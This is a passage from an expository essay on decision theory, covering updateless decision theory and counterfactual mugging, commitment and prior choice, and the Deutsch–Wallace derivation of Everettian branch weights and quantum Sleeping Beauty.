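### Choosing by the earlier odds

Five months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed what people now call updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out as a procedure:

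1. List every policy, meaning every way of assigning an act to each thing the agent might observe.
2. Work out the expected value of each policy using the agent's prior, which is the set of probabilities it starts with before it observes anything.
3. Pick the policy with the highest value.
4. On observing something, do whatever that policy assigns to it.

Wei Dai writes the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with 100. If its policy is to pay, it ends up with nothing when the coin lands tails and Omega asks for the money, and with 10,100 when the coin lands heads, for an average of 5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it keeps its 100 either way. Paying is therefore better by an average of 4,950, which is Nesov's figure. The agent never lowers the probability of heads to zero, so it still counts the 10,100 after hearing that the coin landed tails.

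An updateless agent can still learn from what it sees, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an agent watches someone draw balls from an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability for red, and it scores more the higher the probability it gave to the color drawn. The best policy is to state the share of red balls left in the urn, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that updated its beliefs in the ordinary way would give the same answers.

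The two methods agree about the urn because it is an additive game, like Beauty's ordinary bets. In the mugging, what you receive after heads depends on what you would do after tails, so you can't work out the best act for each branch separately.

Wei Dai's original formula, which he corrected in 2010, evaluated only the act for the current observation and relied on the prior to predict what the agent would do after other observations. LessWrong, the forum where most of this discussion took place, illustrates the problem in its entry on the theory. An agent sees how a coin landed and chooses 10 or 20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Under the original formula, the agent chooses 10 if it thinks it more than 2/3 likely that it would have chosen 10 in that case. The corrected formula compares whole policies, as McAllister's procedure does,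 so the agent always chooses 20.

### Who gets the benefit

Following a policy after the fact sometimes helps the person who follows it. In a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert with no money when a driver finds you. He is an almost perfect predictor, and he will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him 1,000 when you get there. Once you are at the cash machine, paying him gains you nothing more. But he leaves people who wouldn't pay to die, so the policy saved the life of the person who now pays. Newcomb's problem is similar, since someone who takes only the opaque box finds the million in it.

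When Omega asks for 100, a person whose policy is to pay ends up worse off than one whose policy is to refuse. The policy benefits her only in a branch that she now knows isn't actual.

Threats can work the same way. In LessWrong's example, Alice tells Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. If Bob believes her, he probably won't steal, and she won't have to act on the threat. But suppose he steals a small amount anyway. Carrying out the threat would now only hurt Alice, since her policy benefits her only when it deters Bob. An updateless Alice still carries it out if she originally thought that Bob was unlikely to steal from someone who would retaliate. Standard game theory rules out such threats as irrational.

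Paying the driver is easier to defend than paying Omega. Someone who cares only about what actually happens to her can be glad, once she is in the city, that she is the kind of person who pays, but she has no such reason to be glad when Omega asks for money.

### "You would have promised"

The simplest argument for paying is that you would have committed to it if you had been able to. The obvious reply is that you never did, so there is no penalty for refusing. A real contract would change your situation because breaking it would cost you 1,000.

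It is also unclear what you would have signed, since this depends on when you had the chance and how you reason. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning your brain some time before it reveals the coin. LessWrong's entry works out what each kind of reasoner would do:

| When someone offers the commitment | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | commits to paying | commits to paying |
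| After the scan, before Omega reveals the coin | declines | commits to paying |
| After Omega reveals tails | declines | declines |

After the scan, a causal reasoner thinks nothing she does can affect the prediction, so she sees no point in promising to pay 100. An evidential reasoner treats her promise as evidence about what Omega predicted, and she stops wanting to make it only when she learns that the coin landed tails. A causal reasoner therefore has to go back further than an evidential one, to before the scan, to find a time when she would have committed.

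A commenter on Nesov's post tried to make the unmade promise feel binding with an everyday story. A prize company has two lottery tickets left, one of which wins 10,000. Its van comes to your house while you are out, so your friend Bob pays 100 for one ticket on your behalf, and it loses. Most people would feel that they owe Bob 100. The story differs from Nesov's case because Bob spent money for your sake and you have a friendship to keep up, whereas Omega has spent nothing on you and the only person who would have gained from your policy is a version of you that never existed.

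Another commenter asks you to imagine Omega saying it would have given you 10,000 if it hadn't foreseen that you would refuse to pay after tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. This is a good reason to become that sort of person before the next game, but a weaker reason to pay in this one, since becoming a payer after the coin has landed tails only costs you 100.

The earlier odds could still be your current odds if Omega makes its prediction by simulating you in detail, and the simulated person also hears that the coin landed tails. Exactly one person then hears this, the real you if the coin landed tails and the simulated you if it landed heads. If you can't tell which you are, you should give each possibility probability 1/2. Provided that the simulated person cares how much the real one gets, paying is then worth 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = 4,950 by your present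 beliefs, so even a causal reasoner would pay. But this removes the puzzle by changing it into one about two instances of you, and it doesn't help if Omega can predict you without creating anyone who wonders whether she is the simulation.

### Payers end up richer

Whether payers do better than refusers depends on whom we count. If a thousand people play Omega's game and all would pay, about half receive 10,000 and half lose 100, for an average gain of about 4,950 each. A thousand refusers get nothing. But among the people whom Omega asks for money, every refuser is 100 better off than every payer. Nesov saw this difficulty and asked whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit could be an example of "winning".

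LessWrong's entry on the mugging reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that most people would say yes if Omega regularly made such offers. That is probably true, but people would then have an ordinary reason to pay. Someone who pays can expect the coin to land heads in some of her later games, so being a payer makes her richer in the actual world. Nesov ruled out this reason by having Omega make the offer only once.

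Schwarz questions the whole argument from riches in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which discusses a close relative of the updateless theory. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, you can see whether the million is there. Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees you 1,000 more than taking one. Most people who take both boxes leave with 1,000, while almost everyone who takes one leaves with a million. On his view, a predictor can reward irrational people without making their choices rational.

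The argument from riches can't settle the matter alone, because it depends on whose winnings we average. If we average over everyone who plays, we are already judging policies, and if we average over only the people Omega asks, we are already judging acts. The same problem arose for Beauty, where we had to choose between averaging over runs and averaging over wakings.

### Never wanting to bind yourself

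An agent that refuses to pay seems inconsistent. Before the toss it would pay up to 4,950 for a device that forced it to pay, and afterwards it would pay up to 100 to get rid of the device. An updateless agent would pay nothing to get the device before the toss or to remove it afterwards.

Philosophers distinguish several ways of making plans. A naive chooser adopts whichever plan looks best and may later abandon it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and considers only plans she will carry out. A participant in the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* pointed out that a sophisticated chooser never breaks a plan and yet doesn't pay Omega. She knows beforehand that she would refuse, so she expects to get nothing from the game, while someone who would pay gains 4,950 on average.

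So keeping to one's plans doesn't require paying. The case for paying needs a stronger standard, which is that a good way of making decisions never gives an agent a reason to replace it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved in *Understanding Trust* that the corrected version of updateless decision theory meets this standard if the world is "fair", meaning that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it produces.

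In a fair world, an agent that chooses among all policies can't strictly prefer to modify itself. For any policy in which it modifies itself, for example by rewiring its own circuits with a soldering iron, there is another in which it only pretends to use the soldering iron and then behaves as the rewired agent would. Both policies are already among its options, and they produce the same behaviour, so they have the same value.

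Demski and colleagues find their own result unsatisfying because the agent picks its whole policy in one enormous calculation. It therefore never has to trust a later decision that it can't yet foresee, which any realistic agent would have to do. They also proved a version for Wei Dai's original formula, which considers one observation at a time, but only by assuming that the agent never gets stuck with a policy that is worse than another.

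The standard is also partly circular. It measures each way of deciding by the agent's prior, so an agent that always does what is best by its prior has nothing to fix. Someone who already knows that the coin landed tails, and judges by what she knows now, would want to get rid of any disposition to pay. Yet she would presumably want it back before a new game, so her way of deciding keeps giving her reasons to change herself. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that she is making a mistake when she keeps her 100.

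### Two possible selves

A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma makes refusing look worse. Omega tosses a coin, tells you how it landed, and asks for 100 either way. After you answer, it gives you 10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed on the other side.

| Your policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −100 | 10,000 |
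| Pay only after tails | 10,000 | −100 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. If you hold fixed what you would have done after tails, refusing leaves you 100 better off. The same reasoning applies if it lands tails, so someone who thinks this way never pays and gets nothing. Someone who always pays gets 9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so she doesn't have to accept a loss in one branch to gain in the other.

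In this case, what you would have done after tails determines how much you get after heads. So refusing can't be defended on the grounds that once you know how the coin landed, you can ignore what you would have done otherwise.

But it doesn't follow that you should pay in Nesov's original mugging. An evidential reasoner who cares only about her actual winnings can pay in the new case. She expects that she would reason the same way after either result, so paying now is excellent evidence that she would have paid after the other result, and that she is about to receive 10,000. In the original mugging, paying can only reduce her actual winnings, so she refuses.

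One response is to make the two sides less alike, for instance by having Omega ask for 200 after tails. Paying after heads is then weaker evidence that she would also have paid after tails, and she might have to think about her policy as a whole. But always paying still guarantees her at least 9,800, so she would be choosing that policy for a benefit in the branch she is actually in.

If a prior gives every branch some probability, no policy can do better in every branch than the one with the highest expected value under that prior, since it would then have a higher expected value still. An agent that chooses separately in each branch has no such guarantee, and the table shows how much it can lose. But in the original mugging, refusing is 100 better after tails and 10,000 worse after heads. To conclude that you should pay, you still have to weigh the two branches by their earlier odds, which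 is what the person who refuses objects to.

### Resolute, cohesive and policy-based choice

Long before anyone wrote about Omega, philosophers were discussing whether agents should stick to their plans. In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the best plan and then carries it out, even if she would otherwise prefer to do something else when the time comes. A commenter on Soto's post remarks that McClennen sometimes seems to mean that people can make commitments internally, and sometimes that what is rational at a given point depends on how one got there.

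On either reading, it matters that Nesov's victim never made a plan. A resolute person who heard about the game on Sunday and decided to pay has a plan to keep on Monday, but someone who first hears of it after the toss has none, unless we count plans she would have made.

David Gauthier, who also defended keeping to plans, added a condition. Roughly, it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than you would have been without the plan. The desert traveller's plan to pay passes this test, because he would have died without it. Alice's plan fails once Bob has stolen from her, and a plan to pay Omega fails once Omega has asked for money. The condition seems sensible for anyone who wants to keep assurances but not carry out failed threats, though anyone who adopts it gives up the 4,950.

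Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory goes further than resolute choice because it doesn't require the agent to have actually made a plan. She considers complete strategies, ranks them by her initial beliefs, and acts on the best one. The theory comes in causal and evidential versions and is close to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which adds an account of the agent as a computation. When an updateless agent chooses an output, it takes itself to be also settling the output of any other program that must give the same answer, including whatever Omega uses to predict it.

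Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes policy-based causal decision theory. It keeps the causal view that acts matter through their effects, but it evaluates policies because predictors and simulations respond to what an agent would do. An agent who follows the theory disregards certain observations. Barnett concedes that this is counterintuitive, but argues that the theory could not handle predictors otherwise and that disregarding those observations is an advantage when an agent has to give others reliable assurances.

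### When a series of good choices ends badly

Meacham's theory grew out of a dispute about infinite sequences of choices. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them all to Eve. She enjoys every piece, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden, which is far worse for her than going without apple.

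For each piece, Eve can reason that taking it won't affect whether she takes infinitely many, so she might as well have it. If she reasons this way every time, she takes them all and loses the Garden. If she could bind herself beforehand to take only the first million pieces, she could have most of the apple and stay.

This case has no best policy, because whatever finite number of pieces Eve takes, one more would be better. Someone who thinks agents should choose as a policy would have to tell Eve to pick a policy that is good enough and keep to it.

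Meacham (2010) explains in *Binding and Its Consequences* that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory against such cases. They argued that if a rule leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. Meacham objects that this claim has surprising implications for other debates and should probably be rejected.

The causal halfer who loses money on Hitchcock's Dutch book could say that the loss doesn't count against her way of deciding, because she could have avoided it by signing a contract on Sunday. Someone who refuses to pay Omega could make the same defence. The defence seems most persuasive when the trouble comes from some unusual weakness in the agent. But almost nobody can bind herself in advance for every situation that might come up, so a way of deciding that works only for people who can is of limited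 use.

### Which earlier beliefs count?

Whether an updateless agent pays Omega depends on its prior probability of heads, h. Paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive when h is above 1/101. An agent with a prior of 1/2 therefore pays, but one that started out 99.5% sure of tails keeps its money. Two agents who now know the same things can make opposite choices because they started with different priors.

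The answer also depends on how far back the agent goes when choosing which beliefs to judge by. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, a predictor that asks for nothing and gives 10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you have a box that is equally likely to contain Omega or No-mega. You open it, Omega comes out, and its coin lands tails. If you judge by your beliefs just before the toss, you should pay, because the policy of paying was worth 4,950. But if you judge by your beliefs before you opened the box, you should refuse, because paying was worth only 1/2 × 4,950 = 2,475 and refusing was worth 1/2 × 10,000 = 5,000.

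Both are commitments you would have made if asked at the right moment. More generally, the earlier policy is to pay only if the chance of finding No-mega is below about 33%. Defenders of paying reply that in ordinary life we have no more reason to expect No-mega than a third being that reverses No-mega's payments, so the possibilities roughly cancel out. That is plausible for invented beings, but an updateless agent still has to consider predictors it will never meet.

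Going all the way back avoids the need to choose a moment, but it is hard to know what that would involve. A person has no first set of definite beliefs, and a newborn's beliefs would be a poor guide. One could instead use the probabilities that a reasonable person would assign with no evidence, though philosophers don't agree on what these are or whether there is only one reasonable set.

A more modest proposal is to apply the updateless theory only from the moment an agent adopts it. An agent choosing how it will make future decisions will want to pay in games that begin later. But according to LessWrong's analysis, a causal reasoner who makes this change after Omega has scanned her has no reason to include the current game in it. The argument from self-modification therefore supports paying in future muggings but leaves Nesov's original question open.

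Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) tests a fixed prior in another way. You pay Omega, and a week later it comes back with the same offer, based on the same coin toss. Your prior still gives heads and tails equal probability, so you pay again. If Omega returns every week for a year, you will have paid 5,200 because of a coin toss whose result you have known since the first week. The same reasoning justifies every payment, so someone who finds the later ones absurd may come to doubt the first.

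### Possibilities nobody had thought of

A prior can also leave out possibilities. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility for the first time. They use a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight on. One driver, Alice, faces an opponent who moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. She gets −10 if they crash, −1 if she swerves after the opponent drives on, and 0 if the opponent swerves and she drives on.

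Alice decides always to drive straight on. A normal opponent predicts this and swerves, so she gets 0. But her opponent might be "crazy" and drive on whatever she does. If the prior probability of this is c, her policy is worth −10c, while swerving whenever the opponent drives on is worth −1. She should therefore plan to swerve if c is above 1/10.

Now suppose Alice never thought of the crazy opponent until she saw the other car keep coming. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new idea and drives on, as it had planned. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of this possibility at the start, and follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides that c should have been 1/2, she swerves.

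Open-mindedness makes Alice exploitable. A normal opponent who foresees all this can drive on to make her consider that the opponent might be crazy, and she then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that in general no agent can both always follow the best policy according to its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer to accept the exploitation, which seems right, since an agent that ignores every new idea can lose much more than 1.

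An agent that lets its acts depend on what it learns about others can respond well to them, but they may exploit this. Soto argues that any rule for when to allow this dependence must rely on the agent's beliefs, so updateless agents with different priors may commit to incompatible policies and end up in conflict. In the discussion of Soto's post, Yudkowsky replies that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but points out that the past self must still decide which reactions to want, and may decide badly.

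Even a prior that includes every relevant possibility can prevent an agent from acting on what it learns. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes people who build a powerful machine without knowing whether they value puppies or rainbows. The two are equally likely, and the machine will learn which is correct within seconds. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

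If each value concerns only the world in which people hold it, the best policy is to find out and act accordingly, which is worth 95 on average. But suppose that people who value puppies also want there to be puppies in the possible world where people value rainbows, and the other way round. The expected values of the policies are then:

| Policy | Puppies are correct | Rainbows are correct | Average |
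|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An updateless machine makes rainbows, even when it is certain that its builders wanted puppies. Demski suggests that the machine should instead choose as if the two hypotheses, that people value rainbows and that they value puppies, were parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, each gets what an ordinary agent that updates its beliefs would have given it. Any agreement has to be better than this for both. No policy in the example is better for both, so the machine makes whichever thing people value.

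A commenter on *Geometric UDT* objected that if people care equally about both worlds, they should always make rainbows, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that the builders have true values, even if they don't know them, and that the negotiated policy is better for those values. They disagree about whether a policy should do best on average over what one once thought possible, or reasonably well by whatever turns out to be true. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (LessWrong, 2026) describes the search for a compromise in which an agent lets some of its probabilities change without fully updating on its evidence.

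### One moment at a time

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend time-slice rationality, the view that what it is rational for you to think or do at a given moment depends only on your state of mind at that moment. On this view, an earlier self's plans have no authority of their own, and your past beliefs matter only through what you now remember or believe about them. Hedden supports this partly with cases of copying and division, where it can be unclear which later person, if any, is you. We can usually say what each of the resulting people should believe without first settling that question.

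A person who follows this view can admit that refusing Omega has a low expected value when judged before the toss. She will say that her Sunday self and her Monday self are like two people in a prisoner's dilemma, who can each act rationally and still end up worse off than they might have. She can also say that her Sunday self should bind her Monday self if possible.

The view does not quite rule out paying. It excludes the argument that you owe something to your earlier self, but an updateless agent does not need that argument. She could think now that acts should be judged by the probabilities one would assign without the evidence, and that what would have happened after heads still matters. She would then pay Omega because of what she thinks now. But most of us seem to care about what actually happens, and the idea of a prior gives us no reason to care about anything else.

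In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied suggests a compromise between the two sides. Schmied argues that it would be good to commit yourself, as soon as possible, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. People can sometimes commit themselves just by deciding to, as when they resolve to get up early and then do. Updateless decision theory would then describe what this general commitment covers. Keeping the commitment would be a matter of loyalty to your past self, and need not be the rational act at the time.

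Schmied tests this on an extreme case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover your home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there only because it expected you to take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb, and it makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. If your policy is to take the left-hand box even when you see a bomb, you will almost certainly find that box empty and have nothing to clean. Given what you believed before seeing the bomb, this is the better policy, unless you consider burning to death more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. But now that you can see the bomb, following the policy means burning to death.

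Schmied thinks that someone with a deep enough attachment to the commitment might take the left-hand box, and that it would be good to have such an attachment beforehand. You can agree and still think that taking the box would be a terrible choice once the bomb is in front of you. Schmied's point also doesn't help you if you have never made the commitment. You can still decide today to pay any Omega you meet in future, and if you can hold yourself to that, you will have been right to do so even if the coin lands tails.

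## Does it matter whether the other branches are real?

Nesov stipulated that Omega's coin was practically certain to land tails in every branch, so that nobody collected the 10,000. Suppose instead that Omega had used a quantum coin and that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. Then one of your successors does have the money. To decide whether that gives you a reason to pay, we first need to know how anyone should bet when every outcome happens.

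### A successor in every branch

Some measurements of a particle have two possible outcomes, "up" and "down". Before such a measurement, quantum theory describes the particle as a combination of the two, with a number called an amplitude attached to each. In the usual textbook account, the measurement makes one outcome happen, and its probability is the square of its amplitude's size, which is called the Born rule.

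In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed dropping the step that picks out one outcome. The combination then spreads from the particle to the measuring device and to the person reading it, until one part of the world contains a person who sees "up" and another a person who sees "down". The two parts soon stop affecting each other, and each looks like an ordinary world from the inside. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, argues that this is what current quantum theory amounts to, because no rival reproduces all its predictions, but accepts that the claim is controversial.

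Each branch has a weight, which is the number that would have been its probability under the Born rule. A bettor who buys a ticket on "up" will have one successor who wins and one who loses. She knows this beforehand, so it isn't obvious what she could be uncertain about, or why the weights should affect how much she pays for the ticket.

### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational bettor would treat weights exactly as she would treat probabilities. Ordinary decision theory shows that someone with consistent preferences acts as if she had some set of probabilities, but it leaves the numbers up to her. As *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) points out, Deutsch's argument also fixes the numbers, using only the physical state. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic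 assumptions*, developed it into a full proof. Three of its assumptions matter most here:

- **State supervenience.** The bettor cares about the physical state an act produces, however she describes the act.
- **Branching indifference.** She doesn't mind an extra split that leaves everyone's rewards unchanged.
- **Diachronic consistency.** If each of her successors would prefer one way of continuing a plan to another, she prefers it too. If they are all indifferent, so is she.

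Suppose "up" and "down" each have weight 1/2. One bet pays a prize on "up" and another pays the same prize on "down". After the bet is settled, the bettor's successors can destroy every record of the measurement. They don't mind doing this, so by diachronic consistency the original bettor doesn't mind either. Without the records, both bets lead to the same physical state, with a prize in one branch of weight 1/2 and no prize in the other. She must therefore value the two bets equally.

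Now let "up" have weight 2/3 and "down" 1/3, with a prize on "up". The winner can measure a second particle, which splits her branch into two branches of weight 1/3. She keeps the prize in both, so she is indifferent to the split, and by diachronic consistency the original bettor is too. There are now three branches of equal weight, two of which contain the prize. A bet that pays on two outcomes of a three-way measurement leads to the same result. Wallace repeats such steps to show that any two bets are equally good if they give the same total weight to each reward.

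To compare different rewards, Wallace picks a best and a worst prize. For any intermediate prize, there is some weight w at which the bettor is indifferent between that prize and a bet giving weight w to the best prize and the rest to the worst. A successor who receives the intermediate prize would willingly swap it for that bet, so by diachronic consistency the original bettor can make the swap in her plan. Every bet then reduces to one with only the best and worst prizes, and she prefers whichever bet gives more weight to the best.

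### Why the successors have to agree

Each of these steps starts with what the successors would accept and concludes that the original bettor should accept it too. If she could reasonably disagree with her successors, the proof would fail at the first step.

Wallace defends diachronic consistency by arguing that action takes time, and nobody could carry out a plan if their later selves generally worked against it. People sometimes have such conflicts, as when someone asks a friend not to let her order a third glass of wine, but these are exceptions. Making one copy of yourself and forcing it to do an unpleasant job might be callous without being irrational. But quantum branching happens constantly, so a conflict with every successor would make planning impossible.

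The philosopher David Albert jokingly proposed a rule that illustrates such a conflict. The bettor multiplies each branch's weight by her body mass there, because there is "more of her" in some branches. If the winning and losing branches have equal weight and she is 60 kilograms in both, a ticket that pays 1 in the winning branch is worth 1/2. If she grows to 80 kilograms in the winning branch, the ticket is worth 80/140, or about 0.57. She therefore has a reason to hire minders who will make her overeat in that branch, even though nobody in the story cares about dieting for its own sake.

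### Counting branches

A more natural rival to weight is to count branches. Every successor is equally real, so perhaps each should have an equal say.

A ticket pays 1 on "up", which has weight 1/2. One of the two branches pays, so a branch counter values the ticket at 1/2. Now suppose the "up" branch will split again because the winner measures another particle, with no effect on anyone's money. Two of the three branches then pay, so the branch counter values the ticket at 2/3. Someone who goes by weight still values it at 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

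This makes the branch counter's plans conflict. Suppose the second measurement costs the winner 0.1. Once she has won, she doesn't want to make it, because it would leave her with 0.9 in both new branches instead of 1. But before the first measurement, she values the ticket at 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6 if the winner makes the second measurement and at only 0.5 if she doesn't. She would therefore like to force the winner to pay for the second measurement, even though it benefits no one in any branch.

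Branch counting also needs a definite number of branches, and Wallace denies that there is one, even approximately. Describing the world in more detail can raise the count from 100 to 10,000, and may also change the proportion of branches with a given outcome. Greaves (2003) explains in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that dividing the world into branches slightly differently can change the count enormously while hardly affecting the total weight of each outcome.

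Not everyone accepts this. In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja defends a form of branch counting that differs from the Born rule, and argues that vagueness in the number of branches doesn't make branch counting incoherent. In *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, Saunders (2021) defends another version, meant to agree with the Born rule. But even with a definite count, someone who plans by the number of branches would want to make the winner carry out the pointless measurement.

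Weights avoid the problem because splitting a branch divides its weight without changing the total. Everett had already proved that any measure with this property must equal the Born weights. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) derives a similar result without mentioning bets or preferences, and states that the result isn't a theorem about how agents should divide their confidence. So these results show which numbers to use if we want a total that doesn't change when a branch splits, but they don't explain why a bettor should care about those numbers.

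### Weight as a degree of care

Greaves offers an explanation that doesn't require the bettor to be uncertain about anything. Before a measurement, Alice knows that she will have one successor who sees "up" and another who sees "down". She cares about both as her future selves, just as an ordinary person cares about her only future self. The weights measure how much she should care about each.

In Greaves's example, you can sign a form before a measurement. If you sign, your "up" successor will have to eat olives, which you hate, and your "down" successor will get chocolate. If you don't, neither gets anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1 to you and olives −1. If "down" has weight 0.7, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so you should sign. You sign because you care more about the successor who gets chocolate, not because you are betting that you will turn out to be that successor.

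Greaves admits that this reading makes part of the Deutsch–Wallace argument less convincing. If a bettor is uncertain about a result, it seems obvious that she shouldn't care which of two reliable devices measures it. But if all her successors are real, she might care if one device produces more of them than the other. Greaves concludes that caring about successors in proportion to their weight may have to be a basic principle, much as most of us accept that we should care about our own futures even though we can't prove it.

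*Against Many Worlds* (2026) objects that someone can always ask why they should be rational in the sense the argument requires, so no principle of rationality can give us a reason to treat weights as probabilities. Wallace answers that ordinary probability has the same gap. Most philosophers assume that your confidence in an outcome should match its known chance, and nobody has derived this from anything more basic. The answer seems fair, but it works only if caring less about a low-weight successor is as reasonable as worrying less about an unlikely event.

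### Caring about the spread

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that it matters whether the other branches are real. In a single world, you can accept a small risk of injury because you are confident that the injured version of you will never exist. If all the branches are real, that person does exist, and the low weight of their branch doesn't make their pain less real.

Price imagines losing his right leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to replace it with a copy of his left leg. He is happy to accept until he learns that they will copy his whole body and take the copy's only leg. He feels no better when told that the copy will wake in a low-weight branch. Price argues that if a decision affects many real people, a weighted sum may be the wrong way to make it, and one might refuse to let any successor fall below a certain level for the sake of modest gains to others.

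Wallace replies that a bettor can account for much of this concern by assigning much lower utilities to bad outcomes. She will then turn down more gambles while still weighing branches by the Born rule. If she insists that no gain could justify torture in any branch, however low its weight, her preferences require finer distinctions than any physical agent could make. They would also be almost impossible to act on, since nearly everything she does leads to disaster in some branch of tiny weight.

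This reply doesn't cover another of Price's examples, in which a parent can leave 1,000 to each of seven children, or 1,100 to six of them and 1,000 to the seventh. The second option is better for six children and worse for none, but many people would think it unjust. If more money is better, valuing each child's money separately can't favour the first option. If the children were successors in different branches, diachronic consistency would require the second option.

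The difficulty comes from diachronic consistency, which requires more than agreement over time. If each successor prefers one way of continuing in her own branch, the original bettor must prefer that way for all the branches together. This rules out any preference about how the successors compare with one another.

Wallace's discussion of another case suggests a response. Adam Elga imagined a student who prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in half the branches and history in the other half. Wallace asks why the successor who gets history doesn't simply switch to physics. If she would switch, the plan conflicts with her later preferences. If she wouldn't, then history as part of this plan is a different and better reward than history alone, and the theorem still applies. We could likewise count "1,000 while the others get 1,100" as a worse reward than "1,000 like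 everyone else". But the proof needs to compare different bets that contain the same reward, and we can't find such bets if the value of every reward depends on what happens in other branches. The theorem is therefore persuasive for someone who evaluates her successors' lives one at a time, but it is much harder to see why rationality should require her to do so.

### Quantum Sleeping Beauty

If branching resembles memory loss, a view about one might commit us to a view about the other. Peter Lewis (2006) argues in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* that anyone who accepts many worlds must be a halfer.

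The argument begins with a simpler experiment, where there is no coin and Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. On each day she remembers Sunday but not the other waking. A person who measures a particle while blindfolded is in a similar position, because she has two successors who both remember her but share no new memories, and neither knows which result is in front of them.

Believers in many worlds say that before the measurement she should give "up" probability 1/2, or at least act as if she did, even though she knows that one of her successors will see it. Lewis sees no reason to treat Beauty differently. On Sunday, Beauty should then act as if she will wake on only one of the two days, with probability 1/2 for each. In the original experiment, she would treat tails as if it led to a second coin toss that picked Monday or Tuesday. She would then expect one waking whether the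 first coin landed heads or tails, so waking would be no evidence for tails, and her probability for heads should stay at 1/2.

Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *A thirder and an Everettian*, reply that Beauty's two wakings happen in the same branch. Nothing splits between Monday and Tuesday, so on Sunday she should be certain that she will wake on both days if the coin lands tails. They conclude that a believer in many worlds can be a thirder for the usual reasons.

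Lewis answered that the underlying physics describes a single world in both cases, with branches appearing only at a larger scale, and that the two cases are alike in everything the agent can know or experience. In *Reply to Lewis*, Papineau and Durà-Vilà say that this isn't enough, because someone's confidence should follow the objective probabilities where there are any, and for a believer in many worlds these are branch weights. The measurement produces two branches, each of weight 1/2, while Beauty's two wakings share the whole weight of one branch. This seems right, because similar experiences don't guarantee similar probabilities, just as two coins can look and feel alike even though one is biased.

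A related dispute concerns evidence for many worlds itself. Suppose you think many worlds and a single world are equally likely, and you measure a particle that has an even chance of showing "up". You see "up". In a single world, the chance that someone would see "up" was 1/2, but if there are many worlds, it was certain. If you treat the fact that someone saw "up" as your evidence, your confidence in many worlds rises to 2/3. It would have risen just as much if you had seen "down", which makes many worlds far too easy to confirm. Bradley's *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* argues that thirders can't avoid this result and that halfers are right about Beauty. It responds to Wilson, who defends thirding and rejects the analogy between the two cases. A thirder could try to avoid the result by counting successors according to their weight. The successors who see "up" then have a total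 weight of 1/2, which equals the chance of "up" in a single world, so seeing "up" favours neither theory.

### Splitting a branch and duplicating a bettor

*Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) treats both kinds of case with one principle. Roughly, your confidence about where you are should depend only on the places where you might be, not on what happens elsewhere. The paper uses this principle to derive the Born rule for someone who doesn't yet know which branch she is in, and equal probabilities for exact copies within one branch, such as Dr Evil and his duplicate. It describes the principle as well motivated but not beyond doubt.

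*Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014) gives the resulting formula. You assign each possible instance the full weight of its branch, then divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, which can be more than 1 if a branch contains several instances.

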